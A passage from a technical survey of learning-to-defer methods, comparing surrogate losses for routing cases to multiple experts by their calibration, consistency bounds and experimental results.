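The estimated probability that an expert is right exceeds 1 when that expert's output is larger than the sum of the class outputs. With a single expert, this happens when the deferral output exceeds one half. Verma and Nalisnick give an example with two equally likely classes and an expert who is never wrong. The optimal outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferral, so the optimal deferral output is no more than one half even when the expert is perfect and the classifier can only guess. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the optimal output is 0.487.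 If the network overshoots this by 0.02, the estimate becomes 1.03.

An error in one expert's output also distorts the estimates for the other experts, because every expert's output appears in the denominator. Suppose expert 1's output is wrongly 0.45, and the class outputs shrink to compensate while expert 2's output stays at 0.227. The estimate for expert 2 then rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

This sensitivity can become severe in a large pool. With twenty experts who are each right 70% of the time, the optimal expert outputs add up to 0.933 and leave 0.067 for the classes. If every expert's output is too high by 2% of its value, the classes' share falls to 0.048 and the estimated probability that each expert is right rises from 0.70 to 0.99.

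With the one-vs-all loss, the estimated probability that an expert is right is the sigmoid of that expert's score. This estimate lies between 0 and 1 for any score and doesn't depend on the other experts' scores. It may still be wrong, since a network can give 0.99 for an expert who is right 70% of the time.

### How large the errors were in experiments

Verma and colleagues compared the two losses in 2023, running each experiment with three random seeds. Before measuring calibration, they reduced any softmax estimate above 1 to 1, which if anything makes the softmax loss look better calibrated than it is.

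They trained systems with 2 to 10 experts on HAM10000 (images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories), Galaxy-Zoo (images of galaxies) and HateSpeech (text labelled for hate speech). The experts were mostly simulated. For the galaxies and the hate speech, some experts gave human annotators' recorded answers, while others flipped those answers or replaced them with guesses at a set rate. HAM10000 has no records of individual annotators, so they chose the simulated dermatologists' accuracies in advance, such as 75% on melanomas and 15% on everything else. Experts added later were mostly better than earlier ones, so a good system should have become more accurate as the pool grew.

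The one-vs-all loss had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets. On the skin lesion and galaxy datasets, it was also the only loss whose system never did worse than a classifier alone. Hemmer and colleagues' mixture was very badly calibrated. Verma and colleagues suggest that better calibration may explain the one-vs-all system's accuracy.

Their simulation on CIFAR-10 gives a reason to doubt this explanation. They filled the pool with 4 to 20 copies of one expert, who was right 70% of the time on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The calibration error stayed at about 2% for one-vs-all and was roughly 4.5% for softmax. One-vs-all was more accurate in the smaller pools (up to 12 experts according to the paper's text, and up to 16 according to a figure caption), but softmax was more accurate with 20 experts, even though its calibration was still worse.

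A softmax error of 4.5% is also much smaller than the jump from 0.70 to 0.99 in the twenty-expert calculation above, so the networks evidently did not overestimate by that much in most cases.

Another simulation tested whether the accuracy of some experts affects the estimates for another. One of four experts always guessed, while the accuracy of the other three on the first five classes was raised from 20% to 95% across runs. Under the one-vs-all loss, the estimates for the guessing expert stayed well calibrated. Under the softmax loss, their calibration error rose as the other three experts became more accurate, except at 80%. The guessing expert was the same in every run, so this is good evidence that the other experts distorted the estimates.

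Verma and colleagues call this a safety problem because the system would lead a user to think the guessing expert was better than chance. Calibration error is an absolute difference, so the estimates could have been too high or too low. Overestimation is plausible, though, because the softmax formula raises the estimates whenever the better experts' outputs are too high.

These figures are all for the raw estimates. A developer with some held-out cases and the experts' answers to them could fit a correction after training, but the experiments do not show how much of the gap between the two losses would remain.

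### Why symmetric losses give impossible estimates

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the impossible values to the loss handling deferral exactly like another class, not to the softmax itself. The earlier results had seemed to count against using a softmax for deferral at all.

Their main analysis covers one expert and losses of the form

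$$\ell(g,y)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ell(g,\bot),$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss over $K+1$ options. Cross-entropy gives the softmax loss. The loss $\ell$ is symmetric if it treats all options alike, so that swapping the scores of two options swaps their losses and changes nothing else.

Minimising such a loss fits a distribution over the $K+1$ options, with a share of $\eta_k/(1+\alpha)$ for each class and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for deferral. The true deferral share is at most one half, because $\alpha$ is at most 1. The share for a class can be close to 1, when the label is nearly certain and the expert is nearly always wrong. Some set of scores must therefore represent a share of 0.8 for class 1. If the loss is symmetric, swapping the scores of class 1 and deferral gives deferral a share of 0.8. No expert could produce that share, but the network can still output those scores,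 and converting the share to an accuracy then gives 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Cao and colleagues prove that every consistent symmetric loss of this form has an unbounded estimate, provided that probabilities can be recovered from its scores. Any bounded estimate for the same loss can differ from the unbounded one only on scores that are not optimal for any possible expert. Capping the estimate at 1 is one way to bound it, but it doesn't help much. With the expert outputs of 0.45 and 0.25, capping would reduce the estimate for expert 1 from 1.5 to 1, although the true accuracy is 0.7. It would leave the estimate for expert 2 at 0.83, although the true accuracy is 0.5.

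The same problem can occur without a softmax. If $\ell$ is the standard one-vs-all loss for classification, a correct answer from the expert raises the deferral score and lowers every class score, including the true class's. At the minimum, the sigmoid of the deferral score equals $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.412 for expert 1 in the running example. Recovering 0.7 requires the same conversion as before, and the result can again exceed 1. The one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick avoids this because it is asymmetric, so a correct answer from an expert changes only that expert's own term.

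### The asymmetric softmax

Cao and colleagues kept a softmax for the classes and gave the expert a different formula. Their extension to several experts, in the notation used so far, is

$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K}e^{g_{k'}}},\qquad \hat\alpha_j(x)=\frac{e^{g_{\perp,j}}}{e^{g_{\perp,j}}+R},\qquad R=\sum_{k'=1}^{K}e^{g_{k'}}-\max_{k'}e^{g_{k'}}.$$

The class probabilities $q_k$ sum to one on their own, without the experts, and each expert's estimate lies between 0 and 1. The quantity $R$ is the sum of the exponentials for every class except the highest-scoring one.

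Leaving out the top class means the system can still choose the option with the highest score. If $k^*$ is the top class, its probability is $e^{g_{k^*}}/(e^{g_{k^*}}+R)$. An expert's estimate has the same form, $z/(z+R)$, where $z$ is the exponential of the score. Since this function increases with $z$, an expert has a higher estimated accuracy than the classifier exactly when the expert's score is higher than the top class score.

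The loss combines cross-entropy for the classes with a yes-or-no loss for each expert:

$$L_{\text{asym}}=-\log q_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\log\hat\alpha_j(x)+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\log\big(1-\hat\alpha_j(x)\big)\Big)$$

(The multi-expert version printed in the paper's appendix has a wrong sign in the loss and an extra term in the denominator. The formulas above correct both.)

At a given input, the expected cross-entropy over the labels and experts' answers is smallest when $q_k=\eta_k$, and the expected yes-or-no loss for expert $j$ is smallest when $\hat\alpha_j=\alpha_j$. The scores can reach all of these values together because, with the class scores fixed, changing an expert's score can set that expert's estimate to any value between 0 and 1. The resulting ranking matches the Bayes rule's, so the loss is consistent when the scores can be any measurable functions.

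In the running example, the exponentials of the class scores can be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes $R=0.4$. The exponential of expert 1's score must then be 0.933, since 0.933/(0.933 + 0.4) = 0.7. For expert 2 it must be 0.4, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. Expert 1 has the highest score, so it gets the case.

Cao and colleagues used a single expert in all their experiments, so they did not test the multi-expert version. The table gives some of the calibration errors for the expert's accuracy, in percent, averaged over five trials. "Symmetric one-vs-all" is the version that needs the softmax-style conversion. Estimates above 1 again count as 1.

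| Data | Softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated expert, 75% accurate on 60 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10H, human labels | 6.64 | 2.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| HateSpeech | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise type 095 | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 6.73 | 3.98 | 3.87 |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest error in every row, though its lead over one-vs-all is usually small. In another CIFAR-100 setting, with an expert who was 94% accurate on 20 classes, one-vs-all had a slightly lower error (4.35% against 4.63%).

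The results for symmetric one-vs-all are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its estimates can exceed 1, like those of softmax, yet on HateSpeech and ImageNet-16H its error was almost the same as that of the one-vs-all loss and about half that of the softmax loss. Symmetry explains why estimates above 1 are possible, but how badly a trained network is calibrated seems to depend on other features of the loss as well.

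The losses also differed in how often they deferred. In the CIFAR-100 setting in the table, the softmax system deferred 40% of the cases to the expert and the asymmetric system deferred 7%, yet the softmax system had the higher error rate (24.1%, compared with 22.5%).

Cao and colleagues also tested a practical use of the estimates, choosing which cases to defer when the system may defer only a limited share. If the system selected too many cases to defer, those with the lowest estimated expert accuracy went back to the classifier. With a limit of 10% on HateSpeech, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 25.5% for the softmax system and from 8.1% to 15.1% for the asymmetric one. These error rates also depend on how accurate each classifier is on the cases it gets back, so they don't compare the estimates alone.

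### How class scores still affect the expert estimates

Under the asymmetric softmax, each expert's estimate depends on $R$ but not on the other experts' scores. Suppose the network in the running example becomes too confident in class 1 and halves the exponentials for the other two classes. $R$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the estimates rise from 0.7 to 0.82 for expert 1 and from 0.5 to 0.67 for expert 2, although neither expert's score has changed.

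The link works in the other direction during training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, calculated the slope of the loss with respect to the score of any class $k$ other than the top one:

$$\big(q_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)-\frac{e^{g_k}}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\hat\alpha_j-\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\big)$$

The first bracket is the usual slope for a classifier. The sum adds the errors in the expert estimates and can be almost as large as $J$ on a single case.

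With the class scores of the running example, gradient descent can raise the score of a wrong class. This happens when there are eight experts, each with an estimate of 0.7, the label is class 1, and all eight experts are wrong. The usual slope for class 2 is 0.3, which alone would correctly lower its score. The expert errors add up to 5.6 and class 2 accounts for three quarters of $R$, so the second term is −4.2 and the total slope is −3.9. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of class 2, which increases $R$ and lowers all eight expert estimates at once.

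These terms average to zero at the minimum, so they do not contradict the consistency proof. Away from the minimum, they can add a lot of noise to the classifier's training. The errors partly cancel if the experts make their mistakes independently, but add up if the experts are near copies of one another. Montreuil and colleagues tested experts with overlapping skills on CIFAR-10 and found that the asymmetric softmax lost accuracy as the pool of experts grew.

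The one-vs-all loss has no such link, but its class probabilities come from $K$ separate sigmoids and need not sum to one. Before training reaches the minimum, two classes could each have a probability of 0.6. At least one of those values must be too high, and the system may be using it to decide whether to defer.

Montreuil and colleagues propose using a softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert, with no term in common. At the minimum of the loss, these outputs equal the true class probabilities and expert accuracies. The system then compares these probabilities rather than the scores, because class scores and expert scores are no longer on the same scale.

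## How much does lowering the surrogate lower the true loss?

If the additive softmax loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the deferral loss is within $\sqrt{2(J+1)\epsilon}$ of its own minimum, as long as the model class is rich enough. This follows from a theorem Mao and colleagues proved for a family of surrogates. Bayes consistency provides no such bound, but on real datasets this bound is often too large to be useful.

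### What Bayes consistency leaves open

The surrogate excess, the distance of the surrogate loss above its minimum, can be small even when the system makes the wrong decision. In the running example with both experts, the lowest possible average of the additive softmax loss is 3.229. If a network gives class 1 and expert 1 the same output, 0.295 each, and gives the other three options their optimal outputs, its average loss is 3.233. If the tie goes to class 1, the system keeps a case it should defer, and its error rate at this input is 0.4 instead of 0.3. An excess of 0.004 in the surrogate loss therefore accompanies an excess of 0.1 in the deferral loss. Bayes consistency doesn't specify how small the surrogate excess must be to rule out this mistake, and that threshold can differ between data distributions.

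Restricted models raise a separate problem, because Bayes consistency compares the trained system with the best of all measurable functions. Suppose a network's best weights still leave its surrogate loss 0.05 above the lowest that any measurable function can achieve. If the definition requires an excess below 0.01, no amount of training will reach it, so the guarantee never applies to this network.

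### The H-consistency bound

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds in 2022 to deal with both problems in ordinary classification. Let $H$ be the set of scoring functions available to the developer, such as everything one network can compute with different weights. Write $\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(g)$ for the expected deferral loss of a scoring function $g$ in $H$, and $\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}(H)$ for the lowest value that any member of $H$ can reach. The subscript "sur" marks the same quantities for the surrogate. The bound has the form

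$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(g)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}(H)+\mathcal{M}_{\text{def}}(H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\mathcal{E}_{\text{sur}}(g)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{sur}}(H)+\mathcal{M}_{\text{sur}}(H)\big).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a fixed non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$, and the inequality must hold for every $g$ in $H$ and every distribution. If both $\mathcal{M}$ terms are zero and $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, a surrogate excess of 0.02 guarantees a deferral excess of at most 0.2. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) calls the inequality an excess error bound when $H$ contains all measurable functions.

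The two $\mathcal{M}$ terms are minimizability gaps. For any loss $\ell$,

$$\mathcal{M}_\ell(H)=\mathcal{E}^*_\ell(H)-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{g\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\mid x\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the lowest expected loss that a single function in $H$ can reach over all inputs. The second term allows a different function at each input, so it is never larger than the first, and the gap is never negative.

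### A gap that is not zero

Take ordinary classification with two classes and two equally common inputs, A and B. The true label is class 1 in 90% of cases at A and in 10% of cases at B. The model must give class 1 the same probability $p$ at both inputs.

The best choice is $p=0.9$ at A and $p=0.1$ at B, each with an expected cross-entropy of 0.325. If both inputs must share one value, the best is $p=0.5$, which gives 0.693. The minimizability gap is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. For the error count, the best answer at each input is wrong 10% of the time, but any answer shared by both inputs is wrong half the time, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

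For cross-entropy in ordinary classification, $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$. Suppose training finds the exact minimum, $p=0.5$, so the surrogate excess is zero. The right side of the bound is still $\sqrt{2\times0.368}=0.86$. Subtracting the 0.4 gap on the left side gives an upper bound of 0.46 on the excess error. The true excess is zero, because every model in this class is wrong half the time. With a limited model class, the bound may be far from zero even when training minimises the surrogate perfectly.

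The gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions if the loss at an input depends only on the scores at that input, which is true of the deferral loss and every surrogate discussed so far. Adversarial losses are an exception because they also depend on the scores at nearby inputs. The gap is also zero when the best member of $H$ does as well as the best of all functions. Verma and colleagues assumed a zero gap in their one-vs-all proof, a condition called minimizability.

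The approximation error, a more familiar measure of a model's limits, is the difference between the best loss in $H$ and the best loss of any function. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the minimizability gap is at most the approximation error. The two are equal in the example above, but they differ if $p$ must also lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The best single value is still 0.5, so the approximation error stays at 0.368. But the best permitted value at A alone is now 0.8, with a cross-entropy of 0.362, so the gap falls to 0.331.

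*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) explains that this difference can make an H-consistency bound tighter than an excess error bound, which has approximation errors in place of minimizability gaps. The two quantities are equal for the deferral loss if $H$ can produce every decision at every input, but the surrogate's gap is often smaller than its approximation error. Mao and colleagues calculate the difference for a two-class exponential loss when the labels contain no noise and the scores must lie between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. It equals $e^{-\Lambda}$, which is 0.14 for $\Lambda=2$ and 0.007 for $\Lambda=5$.

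### A general family of surrogates

Mao and colleagues' theorem covers every surrogate that comes from one construction. The construction starts from the identity that led to the additive softmax loss, which writes the deferral loss as a weighted sum of classification errors plus a constant. It then replaces each error with a multi-class loss $\ell(g,i)$, which is small when option $i$ has the highest score by a clear margin:

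$$L(g;x,y,m)=\ell(g,y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\,\ell(g,\bot_j)$$

This is the additive softmax loss when $\ell(g,i)=-\log p_i(x)$ and $c_j=\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]$. Other choices of $\ell$ give new surrogates, and the theorem extends the guarantee of $\ell$ from ordinary classification to deferral.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose $\ell$ has an H-consistency bound for the classification error over $K+J$ options, with a concave $\Gamma$. Suppose also that each cost $c_j$ lies between $\underline{c}_j$ and $\overline{c}_j$, and that both limits lie between 0 and 1. Then

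$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(g)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}(H)+\mathcal{M}_{\text{def}}(H)\le\Big(J+1-\sum_{j}\underline{c}_j\Big)\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{sur}}(g)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{sur}}(H)+\mathcal{M}_{\text{sur}}(H)}{J+1-\sum_{j}\overline{c}_j}\right).$$

If $\Gamma$ is linear, both factors that contain $J$ drop out.

The proof starts with a single input $x$. The value $v_i(x)$ of option $i$ is $\eta_k(x)$ if the option is class $k$, and one minus the expected cost if it is an expert. With error costs, expert $j$'s value is $\alpha_j(x)$. Choosing option $i$ has an expected deferral loss of $1-v_i(x)$, so the regret, or excess loss at $x$, is the largest value minus the value of the chosen option. In the running example, choosing class 1 has a regret of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

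The expected surrogate loss at the same input is $\sum_i v_i\,\ell(g,i)$. The values add up to $S(x)$, which is $1+\sum_j\alpha_j(x)$ for error costs, and dividing by $S(x)$ turns them into probabilities. The result is an ordinary classification problem with $K+J$ classes, in which the classification regret is the deferral regret divided by $S$ and the regret under $\ell$ is the surrogate regret divided by $S$. The bound for $\ell$ holds for every distribution, including this one, and therefore

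$$\text{deferral regret}\;\le\;S\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\text{surrogate regret}}{S}\right).$$

For cross-entropy over all measurable functions, $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$ follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of the square root of their Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example with tied outputs, the surrogate regret is 0.00385 and $S$ is 2.2, so the deferral regret is at most $2.2\sqrt{2\times0.00385/2.2}=0.13$, compared with an actual regret of 0.1.

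The last step averages over inputs, using Jensen's inequality to move the average inside $\Gamma$, which is concave. The printed proof treats $S$ as a constant, although it varies with $x$. Replacing $S$ with its largest possible value, which is $J+1$ for error costs, fixes this because the right-hand side never decreases as $S$ grows.

### Bounds for particular losses

The table lists bounds for several base losses, assuming 0–1 costs and no minimizability gaps. The last column gives each bound's value for ten classes, three experts and a surrogate excess of 0.01.

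| Base loss | $\ell(g,i)$ | Bound on the excess deferral loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | $-\log p_i$ | $\sqrt{2(J+1)\epsilon}$ | 0.28 |
| Sum-exponential | $\sum_{i'\neq i}e^{g_{i'}-g_i}$ | $\sqrt{2(J+1)\epsilon}$ | 0.28 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $a=0.7$ | $(1-p_i^{a})/a$ | $\sqrt{2(K+J)^{a}(J+1)\epsilon}$ | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error | $1-p_i$ | $(K+J)\,\epsilon$ | 0.13 |
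| Squared hinge on score differences | $\sum_{i'\neq i}\max(0,1-g_i+g_{i'})^2$ | $\sqrt{(J+1)\epsilon}$ | 0.20 |
| Margin loss on score differences | $\sum_{i'\neq i}\min\{1,\max(0,1-(g_i-g_{i'})/\rho)\}$ | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Hinge, scores summing to zero | $\sum_{i'\neq i}\max(0,1+g_{i'})$ | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 |

(These differ from the printed bounds in two ways. Mao and colleagues put the largest possible $S$ outside $\Gamma$ and the smallest inside, which gives $(J+1)\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for the logistic loss. Montreuil and colleagues cite the tighter form in the table. The printed bounds for generalized cross-entropy and mean absolute error also contain $K$ where the proof needs $K+J$, since the base loss has to separate all the options.)

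Halving the surrogate excess halves a linear bound but reduces a square-root bound by only 29%. This is an advantage of the losses with linear bounds, but they also have drawbacks. The mean absolute error barely corrects a network when it is badly wrong. If the true class has a softmax output of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −0.0099, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy. The margin loss has a separate term for each wrong option, and that term is flat whenever the wrong option leads, so it does not correct the mistake. The hinge loss in the last row is convex, but at its minimum the best option has a score of $K+J-1$ and every other option has −1, so the scores contain no estimate of how accurate an expert is.

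Montreuil and colleagues' experiments show that a surrogate with a linear bound can still perform poorly in practice. They tested a loss that Mao and others proposed in 2025, which is one minus the total softmax output of the true class and all correct experts. This loss has a linear bound with a constant of $K+J$. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with it was right on only about 11% of images, roughly the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

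### Does the guarantee have to weaken with more experts?

The table shows how the bounds for the additive softmax loss grow with $J$ when the surrogate excess is 0.01. The last column gives a tighter bound from a direct calculation.

| Experts | Printed bound, $(J+1)\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ | Bound from the proof, $\sqrt{2(J+1)\epsilon}$ | Direct calculation, $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
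| 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 2.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative because the deferral loss cannot exceed 1. Mao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adding experts weakens the bound but can also lower the best deferral loss the system could reach.

The direct calculation does not go through a general $\Gamma$. Suppose that at some input the system picks option $a$ although option $b$ has a higher value. The softmax output of $a$ must then be at least as large as that of $b$. The smallest surrogate excess at which this can happen leaves every other option at its optimal output and splits the rest equally between $a$ and $b$. That excess is

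$$v_a\log\frac{2v_a}{v_a+v_b}+v_b\log\frac{2v_b}{v_a+v_b}\;\ge\;\frac{(v_b-v_a)^2}{2(v_a+v_b)},$$

where the inequality is again Pinsker's. The other experts have dropped out. Since $v_a+v_b$ is at most 2, a regret of $v_b-v_a$ requires a surrogate excess of at least $(v_b-v_a)^2/4$. Averaging over inputs gives an excess deferral loss of at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for any number of experts. This holds for all measurable functions and, once the minimizability gaps are added, for any class that can produce every combination of scores at each input. In the example with tied outputs, $v_a+v_b$ is 1.3, and the inequality limits the regret to 0.10, which is the actual value to two decimals.

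The constant's growth with $J$ therefore comes from the proof rather than from the additive softmax loss. Montreuil and colleagues treat this growth as a disadvantage of that loss compared with their decoupled loss, the one with a softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert. The constant of the decoupled loss stays fixed as $J$ grows if each expert's weight in the loss does not change. The direct calculation gives the additive softmax loss a fixed constant too, so having one no longer distinguishes the decoupled loss.

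They also point out that the one-vs-all loss has had no explicit constant. For the logistic version, a similar argument bounds the regret by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the system wrongly prefers $a$ to $b$, its estimates for the two options must together be off by at least $v_b-v_a$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each yes-or-no problem then shows that the surrogate excess is at least $(v_b-v_a)^2$. In the running example, the smallest excess that leads the system to choose class 1 over expert 1 is 0.0110, for which the bound allows a regret of up to 0.105.

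The constants cannot be compared directly because each $\epsilon$ is in the units of its own loss. Multiplying a loss by four would halve its constant without changing the trained system, so a constant half as large does not make the one-vs-all loss twice as good. The one-vs-all loss adds up the excesses of $K+J$ separate problems. With ten classes and nine experts, a total excess of 0.01 requires an average of about 0.0005 per problem. Adding an expert may therefore raise $\epsilon$ even if the constant stays the same.

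Liu and colleagues saw accuracy on ImageNet fall as they added experts, which does not contradict these bounds. The bounds limit the excess deferral loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss, but they don't guarantee that training will make the excess surrogate loss small.

### A bound for finite samples

A developer cannot read $\epsilon$ off the training loss. The value of 3.233 in the running example is close to the minimum only because the minimum is 3.229, and that number depends on the true class probabilities and expert accuracies, which nobody knows in practice. Mao and colleagues therefore also bound $\epsilon$ itself. Let $\hat g$ be the function in $H$ with the lowest average surrogate loss on $N$ independent training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its surrogate excess satisfies

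$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{sur}}(\hat g)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{sur}}(H)\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(H)+2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(H)$ measures how well the losses of functions in $H$ can match random signs on a sample of size $N$, and $B$ is the largest value the surrogate can take. Inserting this into the main theorem bounds the excess deferral loss. (The printed bound has the surrogate's minimizability gap on the left-hand side, where the main theorem has the deferral loss's gap.) According to Mao and colleagues, this bound was the first finite-sample guarantee for minimising a surrogate with several experts.

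The guarantee is very weak at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the additive softmax loss is used with ten classes, three experts and scores between −5 and 5. If all three experts are right and the network gives them and the true class the lowest possible scores, the loss is about 49, so $B=49$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about 0.6, and the theorem bounds the excess deferral loss by 2.2, which is too large to rule anything out. Even if the complexity term were zero, reducing the bound to 0.1 would require more than ten billion examples.

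$B$ also grows with the number of experts, roughly in proportion to $J+1$, because the surrogate has one term for the true class and up to $J$ more for the experts. Smaller scores reduce $B$, and Mao and colleagues take the bound as a reason to regularise by limiting the size of the scores and the complexity of the model. But tighter limits can raise the lowest deferral loss that the model class can reach, so the bound alone does not determine how tight they should be.

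Bounds of this kind also exist for systems that train the rejector after the classifier, for example in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

### What the experiments measured

Mao and colleagues tested their family of surrogate losses on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used generalized cross-entropy with $a=0.7$ as the base loss. The classifier and the deferral model were small networks (ResNet-4). The experts were larger ResNets with 10, 16 and 28 layers, trained beforehand on the same data. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

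| Data and cost | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, errors only | 92.08 | 93.18 | 93.46 |
| CIFAR-10, errors only | 73.31 | 77.12 | 78.71 |
| SVHN, errors plus a fee | 92.36 | 93.23 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-10, errors plus a fee | 73.70 | 76.29 | 76.43 |

Accuracy rose with each added expert, but each new expert was also a larger network than the ones before it. The results therefore mostly show that the system can use a better expert, and do not separate this from the effect of having more experts.

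The theorem doesn't cover the runs with fees, because it allows costs of at most 1. In those runs, an error cost 1 and the fee added 0.10 to 0.14 on SVHN and 0.30 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10, so a wrong expert cost more than 1. With cross-entropy, the loss could then have fallen without limit. It stayed bounded because generalized cross-entropy can't exceed $1/a$.

Another experiment on CIFAR-10 used two simulated specialists. Expert 1 was always right on the first three classes and guessed on the others, and expert 2 did the same for the next three classes. The system reached 92.19% accuracy, compared with 91.39% for the one-vs-all loss. It sent 49.7% of the images in expert 1's classes to expert 1 and 3.6% to expert 2. In expert 2's classes, it sent 63.1% to expert 2 and 3.3% to expert 1. On the remaining four classes, where both experts guessed, it left 92.9% of the images to the classifier.

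The system therefore learned which specialist to use, but it still classified 46.8% of the images in expert 1's classes itself. Expert 1 was never wrong on these images, so deferring to it could not have hurt. The experiments report accuracy and deferral rates but not the surrogate excess, so they cannot show how close the bounds are to a trained network's losses.

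## What is guaranteed when the model class is limited?

Even when a model class contains a system that makes no mistakes, minimising the additive softmax or one-vs-all loss within that class can produce a system that makes some. At least one Bayes-consistent loss rules this out, but its gradient is weak when the system is badly wrong, and its outputs do not estimate how accurate the experts are.

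### A perfect system that the usual losses miss

A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if it finds a perfect system whenever $H$ contains one. More precisely, suppose that some $g^*$ in $H$ has $\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(g^*)=0$. Then for any sequence $g_1,g_2,\dots$ in $H$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{sur}}(g_n)\to\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{sur}}(H)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(g_n)\to 0.$$

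(The published definitions refer to an exact minimiser. Softmax outputs never quite reach 1, so the losses in this section often only approach their minimum.)

The following example has one input feature $x$, two classes and one expert. Every score must be a straight-line function of $x$.

| Position | Share of cases | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | 10% | class 1 | wrong |
| $x=0$ | 10% | class 2 | wrong |
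| $x=1$ | 80% | class 1 | right |

The scores $g_1=-x$, $g_2=0.5$ and $g_\bot=x$ make no mistakes. They give class 1 at the left position, class 2 in the middle and deferral on the right.

Minimizing the softmax loss does not produce this system or any other perfect one. In a perfect system, class 2 must score below class 1 at $x=-1$ and above it at $x=0$. The difference between the two scores is linear in $x$, so class 2 must also score above class 1 at $x=1$. But the label there is class 1, and the softmax loss is $-\log p_1-\log p_\bot$ even though the system defers. With $p_2\geq p_1$, this loss is at least $\log 8\approx2.08$, so the average loss of a perfect system is at least 0.8 × 2.08 = 1.66.

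An imperfect system can reach 1.44. Its output for class 1 is nine times its output for class 2 everywhere. Its output for the expert equals its output for class 1 at $x=1$ and is almost zero elsewhere. The system predicts class 1 at $x=0$, so it is wrong on 10% of cases.

The one-vs-all loss fails on the same data. It fits $g_1$ separately, by logistic regression on the labels yes, no, yes. The best straight line gives class 1 probabilities of 0.58, 0.83 and 0.95 at the three positions, and $g_2 = -g_1$. The system again predicts class 1 at $x=0$. Adding experts who are always wrong doesn't change either argument, so the multi-expert versions of both losses lack the property too.

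*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) first identified the problem. Its proof for the softmax loss uses four regions of data and three classes, and each score can be high in only one region. The expert is right only in the largest region. A perfect system defers there, and its score for that region's class is high in a smaller region with the same label. But the softmax loss is lower if that class score is high in the largest region instead of in the smaller one, even though the expert already handles every case in the largest region.

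### Losses that find the perfect system

The 2018 loss of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel does have the property, although Mozannar and Sontag had shown that it is not Bayes consistent. This loss is the mixture with its weights outside the logarithm, so if the system defers with near certainty to an expert who is right, the classifier's mistake on that case adds almost nothing to the loss.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed another loss that does not charge the classifier for deferred cases:

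$$L_{\text{RS}}=-\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\bot(x)\big)$$

They multiply it by 2, which does not affect the minimum. When the expert is right, the network can put its output on the true class, on deferral or on both. In the three-position example, multiplying the perfect scores by 10 lowers the average of this loss to 0.007. The softmax loss of the same system is about 16.

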